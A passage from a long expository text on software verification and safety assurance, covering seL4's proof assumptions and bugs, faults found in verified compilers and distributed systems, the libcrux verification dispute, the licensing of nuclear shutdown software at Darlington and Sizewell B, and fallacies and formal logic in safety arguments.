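| The C compiler is correct | No longer needed on some processors | Unfinished work elsewhere |
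| The assembly code is correct | Stands, for about 340 lines on ARM processors | Unfinished work |
| The boot code sets the kernel up correctly | Stands, for about 1,200 lines | Unfinished work |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | Stands | Unfinished work |
| The kernel's own memory behaves in a standard way | The developers proved conditions for this, but may have missed some | Unfinished work |
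| The hardware works as the model predicts | Stands | Assumption about the world |
| Devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel | Stands, unless someone verifies their drivers | Assumption about the world, partly unfinished work |
| Secrets can leak only through channels in the model | Stands for the confidentiality proof, though the developers know it is false for timing | Assumption about the world |

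The boot code matters more than its length suggests because the induction must start from a state in which the levels match, and the boot code has to produce that state. In July 2026, *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still listed unverified initialisation code among the kernel's limitations.

The seL4 developers removed the assumption that the compiler works correctly without proving the compiler itself correct. They use an automatic tool to show that the compiled kernel behaves the same way as the C code. Heiser (2021) announced this result for the RISC-V processor family in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. The tool relies partly on automatic solvers that give less assurance than the proof assistant Isabelle.

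A buyer also has to check which proofs cover which version of seL4. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the C code proof for the 64-bit Intel version leaves out the "fast path", an optimised route for common requests. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel and that "verified" does not mean zero bugs.

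In July 2026 the seL4 developers fixed a bug that showed why the assumptions matter. A program could ask the kernel to carry out a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed. According to the release notes (seL4, 2026), which rate the bug critical, it affected all earlier versions, including verified configurations for some 32-bit ARM processors. Only programs with certain rights over memory could trigger it.

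The refinement theorem was still true. Klein and colleagues had assumed that cache operations do not affect the rest of the kernel, and had added that this holds only if the kernel uses them correctly. The assumption was therefore partly about software, not only hardware, and that part could have been proved. In 2009 they had suggested extra checks that would have turned requirements of this kind into something to prove.

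The same release fixed a more dangerous fault, which let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in unverified Intel configurations. It also announced a finished proof for a real-time version of the kernel on RISC-V. According to the release notes, that proof and a similar one in progress for ARM exposed several of the problems fixed in the release.

### Where testers found faults in verified systems

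Klein and colleagues had good reason to list the compiler as a risk. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers over three years and reported more than 325 faults, including 79 in GCC, the compiler used for seL4. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the correct result in advance.

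One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that covers most of its work. The testers found six faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the source program. Because of one fault, the compiled code treated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although it is always true because `1 && x` is always 0 or 1.

Two more faults came from an error in the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768, but the description left out this limit and CompCert produced −44,432. The proof relied on the description, so it could not reveal the mistake. The assembler, the program that runs next, rejected the instruction.

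Yang and colleagues found no faults in CompCert's middle stages, where a compiler optimises the program, although they found faults there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 the developer had extended the proof to part of the front end, and six years of processor time spent testing the new version had produced no wrong results. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the testers had designed Csmith to find faults in the middle stages. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the evidence does not cover those parts of the language.

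A second group of testers studied distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The testers found 16 faults over more than eight months of reading the code, simulating network and disk problems, and checking whether faults in one system also occurred in the others.

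| Where the fault lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi's server expected every network read to return a whole request, and crashed when one returned only part |
| The verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet build script overlooked crashes of the prover and reported that the program had passed |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

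IronFleet's server filtered out repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the filter off, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers said they already knew the specification did not cover repeats and did not regard this as a bug. They added a comment to the code to make the omission clear. A customer who assumed that "verified" included protection against repeats would have been mistaken, even though the code and the proof were sound.

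One of the 11 shim-layer faults was a crash in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while preparing the updates. The proof did not cover memory use.

None of the faults were in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement, which are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of fault reports for four widely used unverified systems and counted 12 protocol faults. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But they offer the plausible explanation that a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the checker has a matching mistake, whereas one mistake is enough to do harm in unverified code.

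### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen develops libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library. It implements ML-KEM, a US standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's marketing claims that the library "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". Cryspen's staff had earlier made a more specific claim in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024), where they explained how they proved that their ML-KEM code was functionally correct and would never stop abruptly with an error. In slides for the 2025 OpenSSL Conference, the company called its ML-KEM code formally verified but also stated that its checks did not rule out leaks introduced by the compiler.

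Symbolic Software, which published its criticism on 5 February 2026, sells cryptographic audits. In May it announced its own library for the same task as hpke-rs, another Cryspen library it had criticised. It therefore had something to gain from the dispute, but anyone can check its main findings against the published code.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied for the company a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that developers should resist simplifying their guarantees to reach a larger audience, and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation. The guarantees covered only the verified modules. Users also had to trust the Rust compiler, system libraries, the proof tool F\* and hax, which translates Rust code into F\*. The library was still a pre-release version, and Bhargavan advised people to talk to the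 developers before using it.

Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code. He introduced one himself, in a fallback routine that never ran on the machines he used for testing. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

His account of HACL\*, an older library that supplies some of libcrux's code, supports his general argument. Developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from its verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, they found mistakes in the specifications twice. Users more commonly found faults in the unverified C.

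Symbolic Software responded the same day with three faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs. The easiest to check concerns rounding. ML-KEM saves space by squeezing numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits, and later expands them again. To expand a stored number y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

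correct rule: (3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

libcrux's specification: (3329y + 1664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1,664 is right for squeezing, where the divisor is 3,329, but somebody had apparently copied it into the rule for expanding. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software exaggerates when it says that the specification's rule and the correct one disagree on every input for the values of d that ML-KEM uses, because when d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

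The second fault was also in the specification. ML-KEM converts polynomials into another form to multiply them quickly, and the specification added a converted polynomial to unconverted ones. The third fault was a lemma, a minor theorem used in a larger proof, stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

The running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. Because the code and the specification give different results, anyone who had tried to finish the proof would have failed and found the mistake. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even a finished proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification.

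According to Symbolic Software, F\* never checked the relevant proofs. Cryspen's build settings made F\* accept some modules without checking them, including slow ones by default, and no automated run in the repository changed that default. Yet Cryspen's status table listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment in the file gave a lower status. Bhargavan had written that the developers accept a change to the library only after all the code passes verification. If Symbolic Software is right about the settings, that statement was wrong, and his claim that nobody had found bugs in the verified code is much weaker, because part of that code had no checked proof.

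These three faults are therefore signs of unfinished work that the status table listed as finished. A harder fault to catch is the incorrect specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, that Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software reports in *Verification Theatre* (2026). Some proofs used the specification as an axiom, so running the checker would not necessarily have revealed the error.

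Kobeissi counts 13 faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. In one of the nine, a 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs could overflow, as the infusion pump's counter did, and return to zero. The program would then reuse a number that must never repeat with the same key, which could let an attacker read or forge messages. Kobeissi also found similar types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document and run their proofs.

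Cryspen fixed several of the faults. Its security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them. Symbolic Software continued the argument in April with *The Verification Facade* (2026), in which it claimed 16 faults across six Cryspen projects and turned its criticism to hax.

### Proving the program and choosing the specification

A complete proof shows that the program does only what its specification allows, if the proof's assumptions hold. The proof assistant rejects any proof with an omitted or open step, unless someone has configured it to skip the check. Any remaining error must come from the assumptions, the specification or the checking itself.

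Errors in proof checking are the least worrying of these, at least for seL4. Isabelle relies on a small core of trusted code, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the core of the verifiers, in scripts, error handling and packaging. Developers can look for such faults by giving their tools a false theorem and checking that they reject it.

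More work can remove some assumptions, such as seL4's earlier assumption that its compiler was correct, but not those about the physical machine. As Fetzer argued, only observation can test those.

The specification can also be wrong, as the infusion pump's was. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts that are easier to reason about.

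Researchers can also prove that a specification has properties users care about. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues did this for information flow in *seL4*, showing that the kernel can keep one program's secrets from another. The proof would have failed if the specification had let secrets escape through the kernel's stored data. But the definition of a leak is itself a specification, and the one used here doesn't cover leaks through timing.

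Another test is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet's filter. This test would have caught the mistake in the infusion pump's specification. Suppose an engineer makes the software reset the counter to zero after every hundred strokes. The engineer can still easily prove that the counter never exceeds the set dose, but the pump now never stops if the dose is more than a hundred strokes.

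## Licensing reactor shutdown software without a complete proof at Darlington and Sizewell B

seL4's developers publish their assumptions and leave each user to decide whether to rely on the kernel. A nuclear regulator has to decide for everyone who lives near the plant. Around 1990, regulators in Canada and Britain had to rule on software that would shut down a reactor in an emergency. They had no complete proof that it was correct, and testing alone could support only a modest claim about how rarely it would fail.

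### What failure-free tests can show

A shutdown system monitors quantities such as neutron flux in the core and coolant pressure. When a reading passes a limit, the system trips the reactor, stopping the chain reaction. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and engineers state the system's reliability as a probability of failure on demand, p.

If p is the same for every demand and the demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose testers see n successes and no failures. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a long clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

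(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The same rule gave the limit of 1.5 per cent for the 200 infusion pumps. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of tests rises to about 46,000. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, gives a figure of about 50,000.

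The formula assumes that the tests resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions, which is hard to arrange for accidents that have hardly ever happened. Software may also use earlier readings, so a realistic test has to supply a whole history of them. Somebody has to check every result. If a test fails and a programmer fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced another.

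Engineers can often learn more from testing a physical object than from testing a program. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles readings of 9 and 10 correctly may still fail at 9.5. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official British study group, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) identify this discontinuity as the main difference between computers and conventional equipment. They conclude that engineers must assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults. As with the paired VIPER chips, running several copies of a program gives no protection against such faults.

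Testing cannot practically show that software meets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule above requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove bugs, still require excessive testing. They could not accept the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate that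 it meets its targets, which are often too strict for anyone to demonstrate.

### Why the Canadian regulator doubted Darlington's software

The Darlington plant, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel. Each system has three channels and shuts down the reactor if two of them signal a trip.

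Ontario Hydro operated Darlington, and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the shutdown systems. They put all the systems' decision-making into software because they expected software to be cheaper and easier to change. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), no Canadian nuclear plant had done this for a safety system before. The rod system's software was in FORTRAN and the poison system's was in Pascal, both with some assembly code, and the two systems ran on different makes of computer.

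Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed people on all sides for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). They report that each system could be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time. The programs were small. The rod system had about 2,500 executable lines and nearly 20,000 lines of comments.

The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), had no objection in principle to Darlington's shutdown software in 1982, as long as the system stayed as simple as earlier designs. In 1985 its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had started coding before issuing the specification. By March 1987 the AECB's staff could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements.

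The AECB then hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who reported that the software was not good enough for safety-critical use. His main complaint was that nobody could review it properly. He recommended restructuring it, but Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They argued that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that rewriting it could introduce new faults. Experts in the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the AECB there might be a serious problem. In November 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards.

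By January 1989, a major rewrite of the software would have delayed the plant considerably. Just obtaining the parts to go back to conventional hardware would have taken a year. Parnas instead proposed a way to check the existing code.

### Comparing tables by hand

The check had four stages:

1. A team led by AECL rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables.
2. A team led by Ontario Hydro worked backwards from the code. For each routine it wrote a program function table, which gives every output in terms of the routine's inputs and earlier values. The intermediate variables that make code hard to follow disappear.
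3. Another team compared the two sets of tables and tried to show that they agreed.
4. The teams presented their results to the AECB in meetings with an independent moderator.

In an invented example, a trip signal should come on when the pressure P reaches 100, go off when P falls below 95, and otherwise stay as it was.

| Trip signal | Condition in the requirements | Condition in the code |
|---|---|---|
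| On | P ≥ 100 | P > 100 |
| Unchanged | 95 ≤ P < 100 | 95 ≤ P ≤ 100 |
| Off | P < 95 | P < 95 |

Each column covers every possible pressure exactly once, so a reviewer can see that no case is missing. The columns disagree only when P is exactly 100. A tester could easily miss this difference, and a safety engineer has to decide whether it matters.

The real tables were much bigger. In his talk *Parnas Tables*, Bill Kelly, one of the verifiers, shows a routine for calculating average power that has 34 executable lines and needed about 21 pages of tables. The teams did almost everything by hand, using spreadsheets to lay out the tables. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the AECB, redid many of the proofs himself and asked questions when his results differed.

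According to Parnas, the inspection found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The error came from an ambiguity in the documentation, and the developers corrected it. Ontario Hydro's safety division decided whether each of the other discrepancies affected safety, and the developers changed the code only for those that did. The AECB kept a list of the inspection's findings.

Ontario Hydro also hired the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who recommended a fault tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works back to whatever in the code could cause it. The analysis found no error that could create a hazard, though it led to 42 changes.

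The developers also ran random tests. Welbourne, a British engineer, reports about 10,000 successful trips in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*. If the tests were representative and free of failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is about 3 in 10,000. That meets a requirement of 1 in 1,000 but would not support the 1 in 10,000 that Welbourne understood the Canadians to be claiming for each system. Parnas was not satisfied with the testing. On a visit to the station, he asked to see one result from the trials there and found a discrepancy in it. The staff who checked the results were several months behind.

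### What the inspection cost

Craigen and colleagues put the verification effort at 35 person-years and report that it took a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers, or C$4 million. Bill Kelly multiplied 60 by 60 by 52 by 100 to get $18 million, apparently meaning 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The managers Craigen and colleagues interviewed remembered a peak of 25 to 30 people, so C$4 million seems more likely. The delay probably cost more than either figure, since it lasted at least two or three months and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest.

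Kelly, who later put the cost at more than $30 million, complained that the money had bought "no increase in safety". The error that Parnas described seems to contradict this. Kelly made a stronger criticism when he said that the formal work had ignored the compiler, the timing and the poison system's kernel. The verifiers analysed some timing questions separately, but comparing the tables could not show that the compiled program behaved like its source code.

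### A licence with a duty to rewrite

The AECB allowed Darlington to run at low power in November 1989, after the inspection of the rod system, and at full power in February 1990, after the inspection of the poison system. In its letter to Ontario Hydro, it described the software as "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term" and called for a redesign. Ontario Hydro first had to propose, by 30 April, a programme for defining a standard for the new software.

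Wassyng and colleagues add that the licence lasted for a fixed number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The AECB believed that even a small change might require repeating the entire inspection. The ban therefore kept the evidence valid, since the comparison of tables applied only to the version the teams had inspected.

Ontario Hydro had hired Alan Wassyng for six weeks and he had stayed for nearly ten months, so he knew how much work a second inspection would involve.

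Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote the standard and then redesigned both systems during the 1990s. They used information hiding, which keeps each detail that is likely to change inside one module. They wrote the requirements as tables that nuclear engineers could read, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. This time the AECB inspected only a slice of the finished system in detail, and the developers could not predict which slice it would choose. Wassyng and colleagues consider the process a success, though they helped to create it. Darlington is still running, and Ontario Power Generation's *Application for Renewal of the Darlington Nuclear Generating Station* (2024) describes the station's refurbishment for operation through 2055.

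### Sizewell B and its hardwired second system

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. Its software was much bigger than Darlington's. An International Atomic Energy Agency report, quoted in The Shape of Code's blog post *street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013), puts it at around 100,000 lines, excluding comments.

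The operator, Nuclear Electric, could not rest the whole safety case on this software. Welbourne, whose former employer had reviewed the software, explains why with round numbers. Regulators typically want all releases of radioactivity together to happen less than once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection against them must fail less than once in 10 million demands. The lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000 demands, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide, which cites official documents going back to 1992, and that is a thousand times too high.

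Sizewell B therefore has a secondary system that uses no computers. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would cover all faults and the secondary one only "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The reactor can do without a second system for a sufficiently rare fault. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 years and the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands, the two coincide once in 10 million years.

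Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that common-mode failure limited the reliability claims for both systems. In a common-mode failure, one cause, such as a design fault, disables all the copies of a component together. Random breakdowns mattered less because each system had four channels.

### Two legs to support one claim

The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), wanted more than successful tests. Its approach has two "legs", which the 2008 guide sets out with Sizewell B as a precedent. Under "production excellence", the operator shows that the supplier followed good standards at every stage and tested every function. Under "confidence building", people independent of the supplier examine the finished software, preferably with different methods.

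If the independent team finds many errors, the guide requires the operator to correct them and also search the production process for signs of similar ones, because finding many errors casts doubt on how the supplier made the rest of the software. The operator must then repeat enough of the independent examination to show that the corrected software is fit for use.

At Sizewell B the independent work included static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Analysts used MALPAS, a tool that translates code into a mathematical form, to compare the program with its specification. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, calls the analysis retrospective because, as at Darlington, it began with existing code. Engineers also checked that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code. This dealt with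 one of Bill Kelly's complaints about Darlington and had the same purpose as the later check on seL4's compiled kernel. The safety case also included dynamic tests, which ran the complete system through simulated demands.

The Independent reported that a working group of the British Computer Society had written an open letter pointing to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, "which implies that some errors may remain". Brian Wichmann, the group's acting chairman, thought Nuclear Electric had done a good job but questioned whether anyone could rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric's Roy White replied that the reactor's safety case did not depend on perfect software. According to a minister in Hansard (1993), the NII considered that it was already dealing with any safety issues the letter raised.

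White's answer was reasonable for frequent faults, but only the primary system protected against the rarer ones. According to The Independent, the government's nuclear safety advisers had also been concerned that the secondary system would not provide sufficient back-up and that the software was complex enough to hide design faults.

The two legs can also share a weakness. Suppose each has a 1 in 10 chance of misleading the regulator. If their errors are independent, both will be misleading only 1 time in 100. But the supplier's engineers and the MALPAS analysts may work from the same specification. If half of each leg's chance of error comes from mistakes in that specification, the chance that both are misleading is just over 1 in 20. Only a check on the specification itself, such as a trial of the system with the real plant, can reduce that chance much, because more analysis of the code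 would leave the specification's mistakes in place.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Having two shutdown systems raises a similar problem, because some demands may be hard for both. If so, multiplying their failure probabilities understates the chance that both fail. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, that each system fails on 1 in 100 of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each system then fails once in 10,000 demands. Multiplication gives a joint failure once in 100 million demands, but the true rate is once in a million, even if the two systems fail independently on the hard demands.

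Littlewood and the rest of his study group considered claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they rest on different programs being completely independent. The preferred second system in the British guide is one without a computer. French practice was more permissive. Welbourne understood that engineers there claimed a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for a computerised protection system and 1 in 100 for a computerised backup, and treated the two as independent.

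Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a safer way to multiply probabilities for a complex system, A, and a simple one, B. Leaving physical breakdowns aside, they consider how likely B is to have any design fault, rather than how often it fails.

- If B has no fault, it always works, so the pair never fails.
- If B has a fault, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The pair then fails as often as A.

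So

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in a million. The 1 in 100 figure is credible only if B is simple, which is a good reason to choose a hardwired system. Even then, the figure is largely a matter of judgement.

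The calculation is sound if both probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor is unsure of them, and the doubts may be connected. If the same accident analysis set the trip limits for both systems, a mistake in it could defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability C for such a shared flaw and assuming that both systems then always fail. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

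If C is only 1 in 100,000, the limit rises from 1 in a million to about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from City University in London, develops similar cautious methods. It acknowledges that they can give overly pessimistic answers, but suggests that these could still warn regulators against claims with a weaker basis.

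### What let the regulators accept the gaps

| Gap | Kind | What made up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington: discrepancies that did not affect safety | Unfinished work | Ontario Hydro's safety division assessed each one |
| Darlington: code that nobody could safely change | Unfinished work | The ban on changes and the duty to redesign |
| Darlington: the compiler | Assumption about the world, partly unfinished work | Testing, and a second shutdown system with different computers and languages |
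| Sizewell B: showing that the whole program met its specification | Unfinished work | Independent analysis and tests, and the hardwired system for frequent faults |
| Both plants: proving that software fails less than about once in 10,000 demands | Open step | Two different shutdown systems for each reactor |

The AECB could accept Darlington's software because its main remaining objection concerned the future. The inspection had removed every known safety-critical problem, and all the parties thought the plant should be licensed. Taylor said that the AECB was still not fully confident. The AECB turned its remaining doubt into conditions that Ontario Hydro had to meet, which made the doubt residual in the strict sense. But it was also negotiating over a finished plant that was losing C$20 million a month. It had wanted a redesign since January 1988 and got one only after the reactors were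 running.

The NII had learned from Darlington, according to Welbourne, and made its demands earlier. Three years before Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel, a minister stated in Hansard (1990) that the NII would not permit loading until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system. The NII could accept gaps in the evidence about the program because Nuclear Electric did not have to claim that the program was perfect, and because a backup system with no software covered the faults most likely to occur. Sizewell B began operating in 1995.

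British regulators have kept the main parts of this approach for Hinkley Point C, which is under construction. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point C* (2020) reports that independent analysts will use MALPAS again and must finish before fuel goes into the reactors. In June 2024 an inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) judged that the arrangements for testing the protection system were appropriate.

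## Checking published safety arguments for fallacies, and whether to write them in logic

The nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain worked hard to get good evidence about shutdown software. Good evidence is not enough if the reasoning from it to the claim of safety is faulty. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues searched real safety arguments for fallacies, steps that seem to support a conclusion but do not.

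### Two readers and three safety cases

The researchers found eight safety arguments in public sources and picked three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

- Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, argued that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them. The readers studied nine pages of GSN diagrams.
- A Swiss safety case argued that a clay formation, the Opalinus Clay, could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years. It was 22 pages of prose.
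- A preliminary Eurocontrol study sketched a single safety case for all of its members' airspace. The readers studied two pages of diagrams.

Two of the four researchers read each argument separately and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. They then met to decide which of their notes described real fallacies, and kept 45. The table shows their combined results for the three cases.

| Fallacy | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Total |
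|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Red herring | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The most common fallacy was using the wrong reasons. For example, the safety argument for flying aircraft closer together included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four reasons given for this claim were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training works.

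The Swiss case is an example of omission. It included no evidence for its claim that uncertainties had been treated cautiously. It also relied on a panel of experts to choose which scenarios to analyse, without mentioning any that the panel had rejected.

A fallacy of composition is the assumption that a whole has some property because each of its parts does. The airspace study's argument covered each region separately but left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions.

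The infusion pump can illustrate three of the other kinds. The phrase "safe in normal use" is ambiguous if some readers think normal use includes changing the dose halfway through. Citing the pump's waterproof casing in an argument about free flow is a red herring. Concluding from 200 bench tests that no pump ever over-delivers is a hasty generalisation.

The two readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. One bad inference appeared 15 times in the case for flying closer together. Reader A marked it four times and then ignored it, while reader B marked it every time. This repetition does not explain the disagreement, because when that inference is counted once, the readers still agreed on only 5 of 31 fallacies. Reader A had more training in logic and found more kinds of fallacy.

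Reader A found 24 of the 31 distinct fallacies and reader B found 12, with 5 in common. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by counting how many animals marked in a first catch turn up in a second. The same method gives 24 × 12 / 5, or about 58 fallacies in total, so the two readers together may have missed nearly half. This estimate is very rough because it rests on an overlap of five and assumes that all the fallacies were equally easy to find.

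The study probably makes the two Eurocontrol cases look worse than they were. Both were preliminary, and the readers looked only at the diagrams, though some of the missing reasons may have been in the surrounding text. Greenwell and colleagues judged the arguments, not the safety of the airspace or the waste store.

They also compiled a list of 33 fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. One is arguing from ignorance, as in "nobody has found any other hazards, so there are none". This reasoning becomes acceptable if the search for hazards was thorough enough. The list leaves out fallacies of deductive logic because the researchers thought they were unlikely to appear in safety arguments and that a machine could check for them.

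### Rushby's proposal to check the logic by machine

In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) cited these findings and doubted that a human reviewer would reliably notice a slight change that made a sound safety case unsound. He therefore proposed writing as much of the argument as possible in formal logic, so that a program could check it and experts could concentrate on the parts that need judgement.

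This requires a deductive argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Most safety arguments are inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion likely but new evidence can still overturn it. The difference shows up in a simple argument about the infusion pump:

- A: Every hazard on the team's list is under control.
- B: If every hazard is under control, the pump is safe.
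- C: Therefore, the pump is safe.

Many readers would accept this argument, but a logic checker rejects it. Suppose that free flow is the only hazard, that it is not on the list and that it is not under control. A is true, because the list contains nothing that is out of control. B is also true, because it only says what follows if every hazard is under control. Yet C is false. Some checkers can find a counterexample like this automatically. To repair the argument, its author has to add the missing premise:

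- D: Every hazard is on the team's list.

Now the conclusion follows. D and A together mean that every hazard is under control, so by B the pump is safe.

But suppose the team never considered what happens when a nurse lowers the dose partway through an infusion. D is then false and the pump may be dangerous, but the checker still accepts the argument, because it only tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and can't tell whether D is true.

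In Rushby's version, a premise like D depends on a document. The logic includes a rule that if the hazard analysis is good, then the hazards are exactly those it lists. Reviewers read the analysis and, if satisfied, add a statement that it is good. The program can then list every such approval that the safety claim depends on. Rushby tried this on a small published example with three hazards, and the theorem prover PVS checked it in seconds.

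Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, separated two sources of doubt. Logic doubt concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, while epistemic doubt concerns the premises themselves, which come from people's knowledge of the system and its surroundings. He thought machines could largely eliminate logic doubt. A reviewer could also remove an assumption and see which part of the proof fails.

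Rushby wrote that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft had come from faulty system requirements or from a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements. He also suspected that showing a list of hazards to be complete would be much harder than showing its entries to be correct. Reviewers should therefore worry most about premises like D, which a logic checker can only point out.

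Rushby wrote in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that the reasoning in a safety case should come close to mathematical proof, even if the evidence behind it is open to question.

### Graydon's objection

Patrick Graydon, who later joined NASA, surveyed proposals of this kind while at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, points out that researchers use "formal" in three senses:

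- The notation has fixed rules about which elements can connect to which. GSN is formal in this sense, though people write ordinary sentences in its boxes.
- The argument uses symbols instead of ordinary language.
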